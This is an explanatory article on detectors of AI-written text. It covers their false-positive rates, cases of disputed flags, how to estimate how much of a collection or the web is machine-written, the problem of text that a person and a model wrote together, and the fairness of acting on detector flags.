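On a website that screens posts, people can lose a review or an account because of a false flag, and false flags may be common in one section even if the average rate is low. When Cui and colleagues set Fast-DetectGPT's threshold to flag 0.1% of human texts overall, it flagged 8 of 1,000 human poems and 5 of 1,000 Reddit posts, but none of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. At that threshold, people on a poetry forum would face about eight times the intended rate of false flags.

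### Disputed flags

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw told NPR that she had written all of it herself (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026). The client, who hired someone else, confirmed that she had screened the sample but said that the results weren't the deciding factor and that she chose based on experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the detector results.

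Flags from several detectors are much stronger evidence than one flag if the detectors' errors are unrelated, and there is some evidence that they are. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Binoculars and an open classifier from Pangram on 1.77 million pages with English text from before 2022, so nearly every flag must have been false. The two detectors had 5,278 flagged pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. If two detectors with unrelated errors each had a false-positive rate of 1%, both would flag only about one human essay in 10,000.

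But that result is an average over ordinary web pages, and some people's writing may mislead every detector. In the 2023 test of essays by non-native writers, all seven detectors flagged the same fifth of the essays. A practised professional style could have a similar effect. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors respond to features such as frequent em dashes, lists of three and sentences that open with "notably", which are also common in human writing.

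Some of the text that detectors flag as machine-written is indisputably human. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her 2019 book, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. Callison-Burch's explanation, that the book was in the models' training data, wouldn't apply to McGraw's unpublished sample.

In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review, days after announcing the winner, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and there was no official finding when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

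The strength of a public accusation of this kind depends partly on how many texts the accuser tested, because the news covers only the ones that were flagged. If people check 200 human-written prize stories with a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of them, the chance of at least one false flag is about 63%.

Editors have turned to detectors because they receive so many submissions. According to NPR, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it temporarily stopped accepting them. Its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't use detectors to screen manuscripts, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. His rule is that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects the writer's reputation, but if a detector misjudges a story, the writer will probably never learn why it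 was rejected.

Book marketplaces have asked authors to disclose AI use voluntarily. Dibia describes a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues that ran a detector on 14,419 self-published novels and compared the results with Amazon sales. Books with a substantial amount of apparent machine text reached the top sales ranks, and none carried an AI disclosure. A book's star rating may not reflect readers' suspicions either. In Dibia's own sample, the book that drew the most suspicion had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews said that a machine had written it.

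### Counting machine text in a collection

Some people want to know how much of a collection is machine-written, not which texts are. A detector is better suited to this task, because they can correct the total for its errors without knowing which flags are wrong. The share of texts that it flags, q, consists of correct flags and false ones:

$$q = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

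College B's detector flagged 189 of 10,000 essays, or 1.89%. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate leaves 0.89%. Dividing that by 0.89 (the detection rate of 0.90 minus the false-positive rate of 0.01) gives an estimate of 1%. This is exactly the true share of machine-written essays, even though more than half of the flags are wrong.

The estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose the detector flags 1.5% of human essays, but the colleges assume it flags 1%. College B would get about 239 flags and estimate a share of 1.6%, which is more than 50% too high. College A would estimate 10.5% instead of 10%, so the same mistake matters much less where machine text is common.

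*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* estimates that 4.36% of new English articles from August 2024 were machine-written. GPTZero flagged 156 of 2,909 articles, or 5.36%, at a threshold that flagged at most 1% of articles from before March 2022. The estimate subtracts that 1% to allow for false positives. It is a lower bound because it doesn't account for machine-written articles that GPTZero missed.

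A second detector, Binoculars, gives a rough idea of how many machine-written articles GPTZero missed. Binoculars flagged 96 of the articles, including 45 that GPTZero also flagged. If about 29 of each detector's flags were false, GPTZero correctly flagged about 127 articles and Binoculars about 67. Binoculars caught 45 of GPTZero's 127, or 35%. If it caught the same share of all the machine-written articles, there were about 190, or 6.5% of the sample. The true number could well be higher, because Visokay and colleagues found that detectors tend to miss the same machine texts.

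Researchers have made similar estimates for peer reviews, without judging individual reviewers. Visokay and colleagues report that Russo and colleagues (2025) ran GPTZero on reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and subtracted the expected false positives. Liang and colleagues inferred the share of machine-modified text from changes in how often certain words appeared, without labelling individual documents.

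### How much of the web is machine-written?

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that roughly 35% of newly published websites were machine-generated or machine-assisted by mid-2025. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and took the oldest saved copy of each page. They kept only English text and used the longest paragraph on each page, dropping pages where it had fewer than 100 words. Pangram's commercial detector then classified each paragraph as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated.

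They didn't correct the result for the detector's errors, and they chose the detector after small tests, with only 20 human and 20 machine texts at each text length. A perfect score on 20 human texts is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 14%. But the detector flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so false positives probably account for little of the 35%. Missed machine text would make the true share higher. In their tests, Pangram missed text from two older OpenAI models, though few people have used those models since chatbots appeared.

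The larger weakness is that the figure combines pages that a model wrote on its own with pages that a person wrote with a model's help, and it is based on one paragraph from each page. It also doesn't cover other languages or the many older pages that people still read.

Visokay and colleagues addressed several of these gaps with 5.1 million pages in many languages, from 2019 to 2026, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages with enough text contained machine-generated or machine-edited text. This is consistent with the 35%, because most of the web is older than the pages that Dolezal and colleagues sampled. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com sites but 6% on .edu and .gov sites. A flag on a university's page is therefore more likely to be wrong than one on a shop's,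 unless the detector wrongly flags human writing less often on university pages.

They measured false positives on real web pages by treating every flag on a page from before 2022 as false. They had set the open Pangram model's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. If they had used the benchmark's 1% in the correction formula, with a detection rate of 72.5%, they would have estimated that about 5% of English pages were machine-written before ChatGPT existed.

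The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody has a labelled sample of machine-written web pages. Visokay and colleagues took it from benchmarks, excluding those that overlapped with the detector's training data. Including them would have raised the measured detection rate to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share of machine text by about a fifth.

The estimate also depends almost entirely on one of its two detectors, the open Pangram model. The other, Binoculars, did hardly better than guessing on web pages, where the fitted difference between its detection rate and its false-positive rate was between −0.06 and 0.04.

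That model caught only 36% of machine text in other languages, but the test covered a handful of languages and used output from 2023-era models. If the model catches 50% of such text on the web, the estimate for pages with no English falls from 17% to about 12%, well below the published range of 15.4% to 18.4%. Pangram gave both research teams free use of its products but had no say in the work.

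### Texts that a person and a model wrote together

Both web studies count a page as AI text if a model edited it, a label many people would dispute. Suppose one student writes an essay and has a chatbot rephrase every sentence, while another asks a chatbot for an argument and an outline and then writes the essay in their own words. Detectors classify text by its wording, so at a college that allowed help with language but banned borrowed arguments, a detector would flag the first student's permitted essay and probably miss the second student's forbidden one.

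Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on AITDNA, a collection that records how much of each text a model wrote. In its 258 jointly written essays and scientific texts, the model wrote a median of 77% of the tokens. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts that were more than three-quarters machine-written, while the Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than a quarter machine-written. A student who had used some help from a model could therefore come under suspicion with one detector but not another.

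Researchers disagree about whether a detector is wrong to flag human writing that a model has revised. Cui and colleagues had a program paraphrase human texts and counted flags on the results as false positives. Every detector they plotted exceeded their limit for false positives. Visokay and colleagues would count flags on the same texts as correct, because a model had revised them.

In a 2026 study of 160 academic papers, reported by NPR, Pangram did best of four detectors. It detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and machine text, and in 37 of 40 machine-generated papers that a person had rewritten. Detecting AI use doesn't establish how much someone used a model or whether the rules allowed it. A third verdict such as "Mixed" describes these texts better than a yes or no, but it accounted for most of the false flags among the admissions essays from before ChatGPT.

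### A reason to ask questions, or no reason at all

A flag is useful evidence, though far from proof. At College B it raises the chance that an essay is machine-written from 1% to 48%, which is enough to justify a conversation with the student. If staff asked all 189 flagged students to explain their essays, and 80% of those who used a machine and 10% of those who didn't could not do so, 72 students would be rightly suspected and about 10 wrongly. The share of suspected students who hadn't used a machine would fall from 52% to 12%.

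Detectors can also clear people of suspicion. At College A, only about 1% of the unflagged essays are machine-written, compared with 10% of all essays. Banning detectors wouldn't stop teachers and editors from suspecting machine writing, and most untrained readers do little better than guessing at recognizing it. A teacher who distrusts an essay because it contains the word "delve" may be less fair than a good detector.

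One objection to detectors is that a score gives an accused writer no specific evidence to examine or answer, whereas a plagiarism checker points to a source that both sides can read. All 99 innocent students at College B would also have to defend themselves, even though about 89 would succeed. According to NPR, the Authors Guild told its members in May 2026 that detectors create "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts".

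Fear of being falsely flagged also changes how honest people write. McGraw has given up em dashes and certain sentence constructions, and she sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human. People who set out to deceive can sometimes escape detection by paraphrasing the text or swapping a few letters.

Investigating a flagged text helps only if it can produce evidence besides the detector's score. A school can look at drafts and notes and talk to the student. A client with one writing sample, or a prize jury with one finished story, may have much less evidence, so they either rely on the flag or are left with a suspicion that nobody can settle. The case for detectors is therefore stronger in schools than in publishing. But a school that already collects drafts from every student and discusses the work with them needs a detector less.
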